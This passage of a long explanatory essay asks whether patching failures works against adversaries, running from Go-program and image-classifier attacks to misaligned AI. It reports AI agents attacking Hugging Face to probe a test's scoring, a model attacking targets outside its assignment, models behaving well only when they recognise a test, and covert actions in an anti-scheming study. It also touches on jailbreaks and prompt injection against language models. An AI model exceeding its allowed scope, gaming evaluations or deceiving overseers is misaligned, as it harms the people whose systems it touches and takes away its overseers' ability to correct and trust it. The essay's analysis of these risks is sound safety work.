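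ML-DSA allows a closer comparison, because the unverified library RustCrypto also implements it in Rust and is also young. GitLab's *ml-dsa's UseHint function has off by two error when r0 equals zero* (2026) describes an error in RustCrypto's use_hint, the same function that libcrux got wrong on AVX2. According to the security company Mondoo, RustCrypto also accepted signatures with duplicate entries in a list that should be strictly increasing. Partial verification therefore made no visible difference to ML-DSA at the level of whole libraries. Programmers in both projects made mistakes in the same awkward part of the standard, as Littlewood and Strigini would have expected.

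Most of libcrux's faults were in code that its proofs did not cover. In ML-DSA, the build files listed 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding. They listed the code that signs messages and checks signatures as "admitted", meaning it was accepted without being verified. Both Kobeissi and an attacker could use that list to find unverified code.

### AI as attacker and prover

AI searches have found bugs in the code around verified algorithms. Phoronix's *Rustls 0.23.46 Released With Four Security Fixes* reports that OpenAI found thirteen of the bugs fixed in one release of rustls, a memory-safe but unverified library for encrypted connections. Two of those thirteen were among the release's four security issues. One of the four let a stranger make the program reserve up to a gigabyte of memory, and another could put secret keys into log files. All four involve how a connection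 is managed, so proofs like those of HACL* would not have prevented them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable AI search of HACL*, EverCrypt or Fiat Cryptography.

AI may also reduce the work of writing proofs, so that fewer modules have to be admitted without proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic Rust code into Lean and had two AI systems write the proofs. They state that AI output can't compromise soundness because Lean's kernel checks every proof. They wrote this in May, two months before the kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They use hax, among other tools, to translate the Rust code, and an error in that translation could go unnoticed because Lean checks only the translated code.

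## Neural networks that do well on average and lose to an adversary

Formal verification needs a written specification, and nobody can write one for many tasks people give to neural networks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network does well on a large set of examples. Nobody writes its rules line by line, so it can't have a bug like fingerd's missing length check. But it can still do extremely well in ordinary use and fail when somebody searches for its weaknesses.

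### Average loss and worst loss

Training relies on a measure of error called the *loss*. Write *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) for the loss of a network with parameters *θ* when the input is *x* and the right answer is *y*. Average-case performance is the expected loss over a distribution *D* of inputs, which corresponds to a program's operational profile:

E[*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*.

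Worst-case performance is the largest loss on any input in a permitted set. For photographs, researchers usually permit any change *δ* from a set *S* of changes too slight to alter what the picture shows. They take the worst change for each picture and average the results:

E[max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a network gets 99 of 100 photographs right. Its average loss is 0.01. If for each of 60 photographs some permitted change produces a wrong answer, its worst-case loss is 0.6, even if random changes of the same size rarely cause an error.

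*Adversarial training* tries to reduce the second quantity directly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the aim as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over *θ* of E[max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

In practice, the training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of examples with their right answers.
2. For each example, search *S* for the change that raises the loss most.
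3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed examples.

The formula uses the true maximum, but the search in step 2 may not find it. A network may therefore learn to withstand one kind of search but not another, much as SQLite withstood one fuzzer but not the next. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

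### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program with public code, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It searches possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

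Go seemed a favourable case for robustness because KataGo learns by playing against itself, so its training opponent is always playing to win. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. They could get the victim network's output for any position but couldn't see its parameters. The adversary started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

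The first adversary found a trick that worked when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few weak stones through the area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo was using, they prevented it from scoring the area. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary won by passing as well. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way after training for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

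The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a much deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring.

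This cyclic adversary beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits a move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 2,220 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though a later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%.

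Amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its wins therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would hardly ever lose.

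People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. In the earlier model's terms, the weaknesses had a tiny *q* and a much larger *a*.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began to repair the cyclic weakness in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

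In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the win rates of the strongest cyclic adversaries, including the two that Wang's team had trained. The computing shares count all the computing used to train each adversary, including the earlier networks it built on.

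| Program attacked | Defence | Adversary's computing, as a share of the program's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 10% | 97% | — |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of cyclic positions | 13% | 47% | — |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of cyclic positions | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of cyclic positions | 9% | 75% | 56% |
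| Specially trained KataGo | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| New Go program | Different type of network | 467% | — | 78% |

Any program wins about half its games against an exact copy of itself, so an attacker who uses as much computing as the defender can always expect a 50% win rate. An attack is impressive to the extent that it uses much less computing than the program.

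The first repair clearly helped, but after another year of it, new attacks still didn't take much compute. Excluding the compute used to train the network each adversary started from, attacking the May 2023 version took 1,155 GPU-days, the December version about 1,100, and the May 2024 version about 290. The training schedule changed in between, so this doesn't prove that KataGo was getting easier to attack.

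Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December version that did not involve rings. Go forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position on the whole board. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because doing so would have broken this rule. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider it superhuman. It did less well against deeper search.

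The second defence was an arms race that started with the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 as the victim. For nine rounds, the researchers trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just trained with. Yet the final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits.

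An attacker who hadn't taken part in the arms race could also beat the final victim. Tseng and colleagues took an early adversary that had not yet learned any cyclic attack and trained it against that victim. Using 5% as much computing as the victim, it learned a cyclic attack of its own and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence worked well against this adversary when combined with more search.

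The arms race also seems to have made the victim worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the victim lost 66% of games to the unrepaired KataGo it had started from.

For the third defence, the researchers changed the type of network. KataGo's network processed the board through many small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. They trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of top human players, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games. Adapting the adversary took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program. The adversary's total computing was more than four times the program's, but most of that had gone into attacking KataGo. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

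### Why the repairs covered so little

A KataGo developer gives an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the second study. Fights involving rings vary in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the state of the enclosed group and many other features, which combine into an enormous number of cases. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has many separate weaknesses in these fights. An adversary tends to settle on the first one or two it finds, and training the network on those doesn't fix the others.

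The same developer thinks the two-stone gift comes from overgeneralising. The rule against repetition almost never affects which move is right, and similar arrangements of stones occur in real games where the rule doesn't matter. When he changed the rule, the program's evaluations of these positions stayed the same. As with FFmpeg's slice counter, the shortcut worked for practically every ordinary input but failed on one that an opponent could construct.

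Both explanations are partly conjecture, but they fit the experiments. People find the variants of the cyclic attack about equally easy to answer, since they only have to capture the small group inside the ring in time, but KataGo had to learn to answer the variants almost one by one.

The percentages in the table make defence look more hopeless than it was, though, because they compare the attack with all the computing used to train KataGo. That training took about 10,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and December 2023. If the cyclic positions took up between 0.08% and 0.3% of that, they used between 8 and 31 GPU-days, far less than any of the new attacks. Tseng and colleagues likewise conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computing. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But a defender who wants to be ready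 for unknown attacks also has to do the computing needed to find them.

Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical, and neither study rules this out. In both, the victim also stays fixed while the attacker trains, whereas a real defender could update the program as soon as it started losing.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates KataGo's type of layer with transformer layers. In 720 games that started from cyclic positions, the original adversary beat it 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a similar network without transformer layers. This result looks better than it is, because they didn't train a new adversary against the network, and both of KataGo's earlier repairs had also held until somebody trained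 one against them. KataGo itself now has transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. Nobody seems to have published an attack trained against them.

### Image classifiers and fixed tests

Researchers found the same problem in image classifiers about a decade before the attacks on KataGo. A network could label a photograph correctly, then give a confident wrong answer after a change that people couldn't see. Researchers proposed many defences and often tested them only against existing attacks. They now generally use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking.

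*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports recent measurements on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The attacker may change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 4. A robustly trained classifier from 2020 labelled 70.5% of the photographs correctly when they were unaltered and 40.0% after AutoAttack altered them. One from 2024 reached 79.1% and 53.1%, and the paper's table includes other classifiers that resist attack better. Adversarial training has brought real progress, but after more than ten years of work, a barely visible change still makes a good classifier fail on many pictures it would otherwise label correctly.

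Even these figures are upper limits, because a better attack could only lower them. The same measurements include a single attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the picture to increase the loss. One classifier scored 48.4% against it and another 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the first fell to 42.4% and the second only to 43.1%. Anyone who used only the single attack would have chosen the wrong classifier as more robust.

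Testing against a fixed set of attacks can mislead in other settings too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents trained by trial and error, each against the same 432 trained attackers. The strongest 5% of attackers differed greatly from one defence to the next. A tester who tuned an attack on one defence and reused it on the others would have overestimated their safety.

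### Language models

People attack language models by trying to get them to break their developers' rules or by planting instructions in text the models will read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers got past defences against both methods by using stronger attacks adapted to each defence.

Developers have responded by training models against attackers that also learn. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. This goes further than KataGo's first repair, which used a fixed set of positions. The defenders improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against attackers that didn't learn, including on tests kept out of training. But in some experiments the attackers tended to repeat a few strategies, as the Go adversaries did, so the defenders may have seen less variety than expected from the amount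 of training.

Developers can also add separate safeguards around a model, such as a second model that checks its answers. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks (an invented figure), one attack in a thousand would get through. An attacker who tried a thousand times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer noticed and blocked them. The real risk is probably higher, because safeguards, like separately written programs, rarely fail independently.

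### How far the comparison with software goes

These networks most resemble ordinary software in how people find their failures. KataGo's weakness came up so rarely in normal play that years of use didn't reveal it, but a directed search found it with a fraction of the computation used to train the program. The classifiers likewise fail on changes that would almost never arise by chance. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but they had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

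The fingerd bug and the network's weakness to rings differ in how they can be repaired. A length check added to fingerd stops every input line that is too long, including lines nobody has tried. The hand-written rule against early passing worked the same way, because it was ordinary code around the network. The weakness to rings had no faulty line of code to correct, which is why the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, contrasts it with the passing weakness. Wang and colleagues did find that a few of the network's internal signals responded strongly to whether a ring was closed, and that adversarial training changed those same signals. The weakness may therefore be partly localised, but nobody has used this finding to remove it.

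Training the network on more examples changes its parameters, and nobody can predict which other positions it will then handle better or worse. It may learn the general principle, or only the examples and a few similar positions. A software patch can also have side effects, but a programmer can read it and reason about what it does.

Without a full specification, it is also hard to define a complete repair. The rules of Go determine who has won, but they don't give the right move in each of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. For photographs, the limit of 4 on the change to each colour value is only a convenient substitute for "changes that shouldn't matter". A proof that a classifier withstands every change within that limit wouldn't show that it can handle a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

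## Whether debug-and-patch iteration fails against a misaligned AI

In the experiments on Go programs and image classifiers, the adversary was outside the network. A *misaligned AI*, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could itself be the adversary. Developers fix many faults in AI systems as they do in other software, by releasing a system, observing its failures and fixing each one. Some researchers expect this debug-and-patch iteration to fail against a misaligned AI.

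### Attacks on software and faults in aims

Their case combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a misaligned AI would attack the software around it, such as the test environment that confines it or the program that monitors it. It would then resemble Anderson's lone attacker, Paddy, except that it would start inside the system and wouldn't be limited to working in its spare time. The record of software under attack is directly relevant to this claim.

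The other claim is that an AI's own aims could cause rare failures that ordinary testing doesn't remove. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for whatever best meets some objective, and considers how that objective might differ from the loss that training minimised. Suppose developers train a system to keep a company's accounts, and reward it whenever an auditor approves them. The system might come to aim at correct accounts or at the auditor's approval. Both aims produce the same behaviour until the system sees a way to get false accounts approved, so a developer who tests it only on honest bookkeeping can't tell which aim it has.

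Either claim can be true without the other. A system with the wrong aim may be too weak or too well confined to attack anything, and a system with no lasting aims of its own may attack a server because that helps with a task somebody gave it.

The argument that iteration fails has four premises:

1. Iteration removes failures in proportion to how often tests and use reveal them.
2. A system that chooses actions by their results can reach states that ordinary use does not.
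3. The system may behave differently when it recognises a test.
4. Some failures may not allow a second attempt.

If all four hold, developers could fix every failure anyone has seen and still release a system that later fails in a way they can't undo.

### Failures that nobody reports

Testing usually takes about 1/*q* uses to reveal a fault that occurs at rate *q*, including a fault in a network's aims. Developers can penalise unacceptable behaviour during training, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds once the inputs in deployment differ from those in training. DeepMind (2019) wrote that established methods for testing and debugging software do not suit deep learning, because testing a network on a second set of examples measures only its average performance. Greater ability may not solve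 the problem. KataGo was superhuman at Go and still lost to an adversary, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that feedback can also hide failures. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also learn to make the software fail silently. The silent failures don't appear on the dashboard, so nobody knows to fix them, and customers are no better off.

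He thinks the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers and the raters notice 900 of them. Training might correct all 900 and leave the other 100, which look right. It might instead turn some of the 900 into wrong answers that look right, because these get good ratings too. The raters would see no errors in either case.

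Ordinary debugging is less exposed to this problem, because a programmer can read the code and correct the mistake itself. But Wentworth's description of RLHF as "uniquely terrible" is too strong, because he accepts that it fixes some problems in the short term, and his objection applies to any method that trains a system until its overseers stop noticing failures. He also considers the reply that companies have always created incentives to hide problems, and civilisation has survived. He answers that people in the twentieth century lacked the means to wipe out humanity by mistake.

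Developers can also look for failures instead of waiting for users to report them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a program that continues stories and should never describe anyone getting hurt. They hired people to find prompts that got an injury past a filter, then trained the filter on those examples. Afterwards the searchers took about twice as long to find another failure (26 minutes instead of 13 when using a special tool). The filter's ordinary performance did not suffer.

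Doubling the time an attacker needs helps, but 26 minutes is still short if a single failure would be a disaster. Böhme and Falk's result on fuzzing suggests how slow further progress might be. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, and the first takes a second, the thirtieth takes about 17 years. Developers could run many searches in parallel, but so could an attacker. Software defenders have done better when they improved their search method, as SQLite's developers did, and best when they removed a whole class of faults, as memory-safe languages do. Nobody yet knows how to do that for a neural network's aims.

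### What a search can reach

The case for the second premise comes largely from computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In it, a security expert describes a program with more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. A random input would almost never be one of these, but someone who understands the program might construct one, as with fingerd.

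The expert then says that the adversary matters less than optimisation, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Such a process can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody intends harm.

Scott Garrabrant works through an example in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), using random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of 100,000 numbers has a 96% chance of exceeding 4, and the largest of a million is practically certain to exceed it.

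The same problem can arise with plans instead of numbers. Suppose an AI system scores plans by their predicted results, and a scoring error gives one plan in a million an extremely high score. A system that picked a plan at random would almost never choose a mis-scored one. But if it compares ten million plans and takes the one with the highest score, it has a 1 − exp(−10), or 99.995%, chance of choosing a mis-scored plan. This happens without an attacker, and designers who tested the system on a few thousand plans would probably have seen nothing wrong.

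Garrabrant's other example shows that a tiny error in an objective can reverse the outcome. Numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the one furthest from 0.499 is kept. The furthest possible number is 1, but 0 is almost as far away. With ten draws, the number kept is near 1 about 51% of the time. With 1,000 draws this rises to 93%, and with 10,000 it is practically certain. If the designer had written 0.501 by mistake, the number kept from 10,000 draws would almost certainly be near 0. A test with ten draws would hardly distinguish the two objectives.

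These examples assume that the system can examine and score every option with little computation. A real system has to find the rare plan first, and the history of fuzzing shows how much computation that can take. Many AI systems also start from plans that people might have written, which keeps their plans closer to familiar ones. Garrabrant's mathematics shows what strong search does to rare errors, but not how strongly a given system searches or how common the errors are. He wants people to understand AI systems as deeply as they understand steam engines and rockets. He doesn't ask for certainty that a system is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

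### Security mindset and its critics

Yudkowsky's dialogue divides security experts' thinking into two skills. One is "ordinary paranoia", in which programmers imagine attacks and block each one. The other, deeper skill is to distrust one's own assumptions and design the system to need fewer of them. He uses Schneier's term *security mindset* for the two together.

His example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. If that seems too weak, they can encrypt the key with another key, and so on up to seven keys. But an attacker who can read two hidden places can probably read all seven. A better solution is to store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. At each login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored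 hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still has no password to type in, so security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

Memory-safe languages and proofs improve on patching for much the same reason. Yudkowsky wants designers to take a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. He thinks the system should wait for its operator's approval before using any new ability. Relying on the operator to notice dangerous new abilities and press a stop button in time assumes that the danger develops slowly. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that builders of something new can't look up best practices the way builders of an ordinary website can.

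Critics reply that most of machine learning is unlike computer security, because no adversary takes part in training. If a security filter stops 99% of attacks, attackers soon learn to use the other 1%, and the filter becomes nearly useless. But a training method that produces acceptable aims in 99 runs out of 100 keeps that success rate, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, doesn't search for ways around the method. Neural networks also tolerate changes better than security systems do. Changing one step of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it, but engineers can often average the parameters of two related networks and get a network that works.

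Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes much the same distinction in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Once a misaligned AI exists, he thinks Yudkowsky is basically right. Ten clever people who check its proposed actions will probably miss something, because it selects actions that they would miss. Anyone who disagrees has to show that the AI isn't selecting actions this way, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard for it to find. During training, however, nothing is trying to produce a bad outcome. The risk then depends on how common misaligned networks are among those that training might produce, and the mere possibility of one proves little. If half of them were fine, developers would have an even chance of getting a good one.

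Debug-and-patch iteration adds some selection of its own, because developers keep the networks that pass their tests and retrain or discard the rest. The table shows how much this selection matters in two invented cases.

| Results of 100 training runs | Good aims are common | Good aims are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable aims | 79 | 1 |
| Bad aims that the tests reveal | 20 | 98 |
| Bad aims that the tests miss | 1 | 1 |
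| Share with bad aims among those that pass | 1 in 80 | 1 in 2 |

The tests work about equally well in both columns and miss one network in each, but developers in the second column would have only even odds of releasing an acceptable network. Shlegeris recalls that Hubinger and colleagues consider the second column closer to the truth, since they argue that training has more ways to arrive at a network that deceives its overseers than at one with reliably good aims. Critics expect something closer to the first. Nobody has measured the proportions for a highly capable system, and it isn't clear how anyone could, since the dangerous networks are by definition the ones the tests miss.

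There is also little evidence for security mindset itself. The dialogue offers examples, and its expert concedes that people who have the skill sometimes still build insecure systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company works on automating jobs with AI, make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expected evidence but found theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. Their complaint about the kind of evidence also applies to much of the older work behind the four premises. The history of software provides better evidence for one part of security mindset, because removing an assumption or a class of faults has usually remained effective for longer than blocking particular attacks.

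### When the system recognises a test

A clean test result is informative only if the system would have behaved the same way outside the test. Ordinary software can be programmed to behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars driven on ordinary roads.

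An AI system could learn to deceive its evaluators without an engineer programming it to. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively because doing so earns more reward. If evaluators punish bad behaviour that often goes unpunished in real use, a system that can tell the two situations apart does best by behaving well only during evaluation.

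Let *m* be the rate at which a system misbehaves when it believes nobody is testing it, and let *r* be the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in those, evaluators see misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − *r*) × *m*.

With *m* at one in a thousand and *r* at 99%, the chance of failure per test is one in 100,000. Ten thousand tests would then find no failures about 90% of the time, but ten thousand real uses would produce about ten. Running more tests helps little if the system can recognise them as easily as the old ones. In terms of the earlier model, the evaluators would be measuring *q* under the wrong operational profile, one chosen by the system.

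Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found a version of this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became far rarer across many test situations but didn't disappear. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers added the thought that this was a test to that reasoning, and more common when they removed it.

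Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have occurred only in tests. But the study doesn't show that the models had a hidden long-term aim. People drive more carefully when they see a police car, though most have no plan to commit a crime once it has gone. The situations were also artificial, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its behaviour.

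Evaluators can measure behaviour in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did, or build tests from records of real use so that the tests are harder to tell from the real thing. Both methods bring the test profile closer to the real one. They work less well for the situations that worry people most, such as a chance to disable the monitoring, because developers don't want to give an AI a real chance to do that.

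### Failures without a second attempt

Iteration works only if developers survive the failures they learn from. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this condition precise in *low stakes alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep collecting data on the decisions a system faces and retrain it. When conditions change, the system performs badly for a while and then adapts, and the total loss from these periods is small.

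In symbols, let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output *y* at step *t* and behaves as a well-aligned system would from then on. Let *y*ₜ be its actual output and *y*ₜ* the output of the well-aligned system. Each step then costs *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ*) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ), and adding up these differences over all steps gives the whole loss compared with a system that was well aligned throughout. Training can work on each difference separately. With *T* decisions, Christiano's goal is to keep the whole loss below some constant times

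*ρ* × *k* × √*T*,

where *ρ* is the most that a single decision can cost, and *k* is the delay, in decisions, before the system learns from a mistake.

Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $100 and the delay is ten decisions. Over a million decisions, the total loss is at most 100 × 10 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is at most ten cents per decision. If one decision can cost a trillion dollars, the same formula allows a loss of $10 quadrillion over the first million decisions, so the guarantee has no practical value.

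Christiano can't prove the limit for neural networks, because the known proof requires a simpler kind of loss function, but he gives reasons to expect something like it. He also needs a way to compute the value of each output, or estimate it well, which he considers the main difficulty. The limit further assumes that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or seize resources before anyone retrains them. A misaligned AI might do exactly that, so his result mainly shows where iteration is enough. He thinks some danger remains even when stakes are low, because things could get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

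Wentworth lists several ways developers might lose the chance to correct a mistake. AI abilities might jump so suddenly that the first system past the jump has to be right. The harm might also take too long to appear, as with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly, but no short laboratory test would have revealed what decades of lead in the air did to people. Developers may also fail to ask the right question. In his example, a language model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and nobody asks whether its owner could easily turn it into a bomb.

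His main conclusion is that if people probably survive in the cases where iteration works, researchers can do the most good by preparing for the cases where it doesn't. This advice is sensible even if those cases are unlikely, so we can't infer from it how likely they are. Shlegeris warns against confusing the use of worst-case thinking to set research priorities with its use to estimate likelihood. Iteration also rarely succeeds or fails outright. Its usefulness depends on how fast and accurate the feedback is and how many attempts are feasible.

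Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise more broadly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that institutions limit the damage from unforeseen failures and adapt quickly afterwards. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts this with the "false comfort of prediction" and with attempts to prevent all harm. Narayanan and Kapoor place the main defences against a misaligned AI outside the AI itself, in measures that would also protect against human attackers. They argue that drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judges that the world still has work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks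 but is on track.

The history of software partly supports the view that debug-and-patch iteration could work against a misaligned AI. The Morris worm, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure all did great damage, and people recovered from each and changed their practices. Attackers who wanted to take over a phone in 2024 needed several flaws and a great deal of money, partly because defenders had spent years learning from earlier attacks. Repeated patching can therefore make attacks harder for opponents who search for weaknesses, though it has not clearly exhausted the supply of vulnerabilities.

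But those opponents were people, few of whom wanted to destroy the institutions that might respond to them, and they left the defenders free to repair their machines. People recovered from every failure in this record, so it is weak evidence about a system that might prevent recovery. Resilience also depends on speed. If an attack unfolds in hours and institutions adapt over months, *k* in Christiano's formula is large, and every decision made before they adapt can add to the damage.

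### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, people had to rely mostly on theory and small experiments to judge whether AI systems would attack the software around them. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation on a test of their hacking ability, but hundreds of them communicated and took part in the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated first-hand and judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

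This is strong evidence that current agents can and sometimes will attack real systems that their developers never meant them to touch. It also illustrates the second premise, since the agents were pursuing results and found a way to get them that the test's designers had not blocked. The agents were misaligned in that episode, on the plain definition of the word, because nobody intended them to pursue the score that way.

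It is much weaker evidence of the intent that the full argument depends on. An agent that attacks a server to learn how a test is scored may lose interest when the test ends. METR saw nothing to suggest that these agents wanted to survive, gain power or deceive people about a lasting aim, though it had to infer their motives from what they wrote and did. The agents had also been told to hack something, so hacking the wrong target was a smaller step than it would be for a system told to write an invoice.

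In August the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. The safeguards that normally block hacking requests were switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in a sizeable minority of runs. An earlier OpenAI model did this far less often.

Repeated runs show that the behaviour wasn't a one-off, which a single incident can't show. But the rate applies only to that simulation with those safeguards off, and nobody can convert it into a rate for ordinary customers. If the model recognised the simulation, the result is even harder to interpret, because the model might have attacked more freely if it thought the targets weren't real, or less freely if it expected somebody to be watching.

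The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence about debug-and-patch iteration. A system that was searching for results exposed a weakness in the test environment that ordinary use had not revealed. People then noticed the attack, investigated it and had the chance to fix what had gone wrong. The agents were not hiding a lasting aim, as far as anyone can tell, and the damage was repairable, so the incident did not test the last two premises.

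### Proof instead of patches

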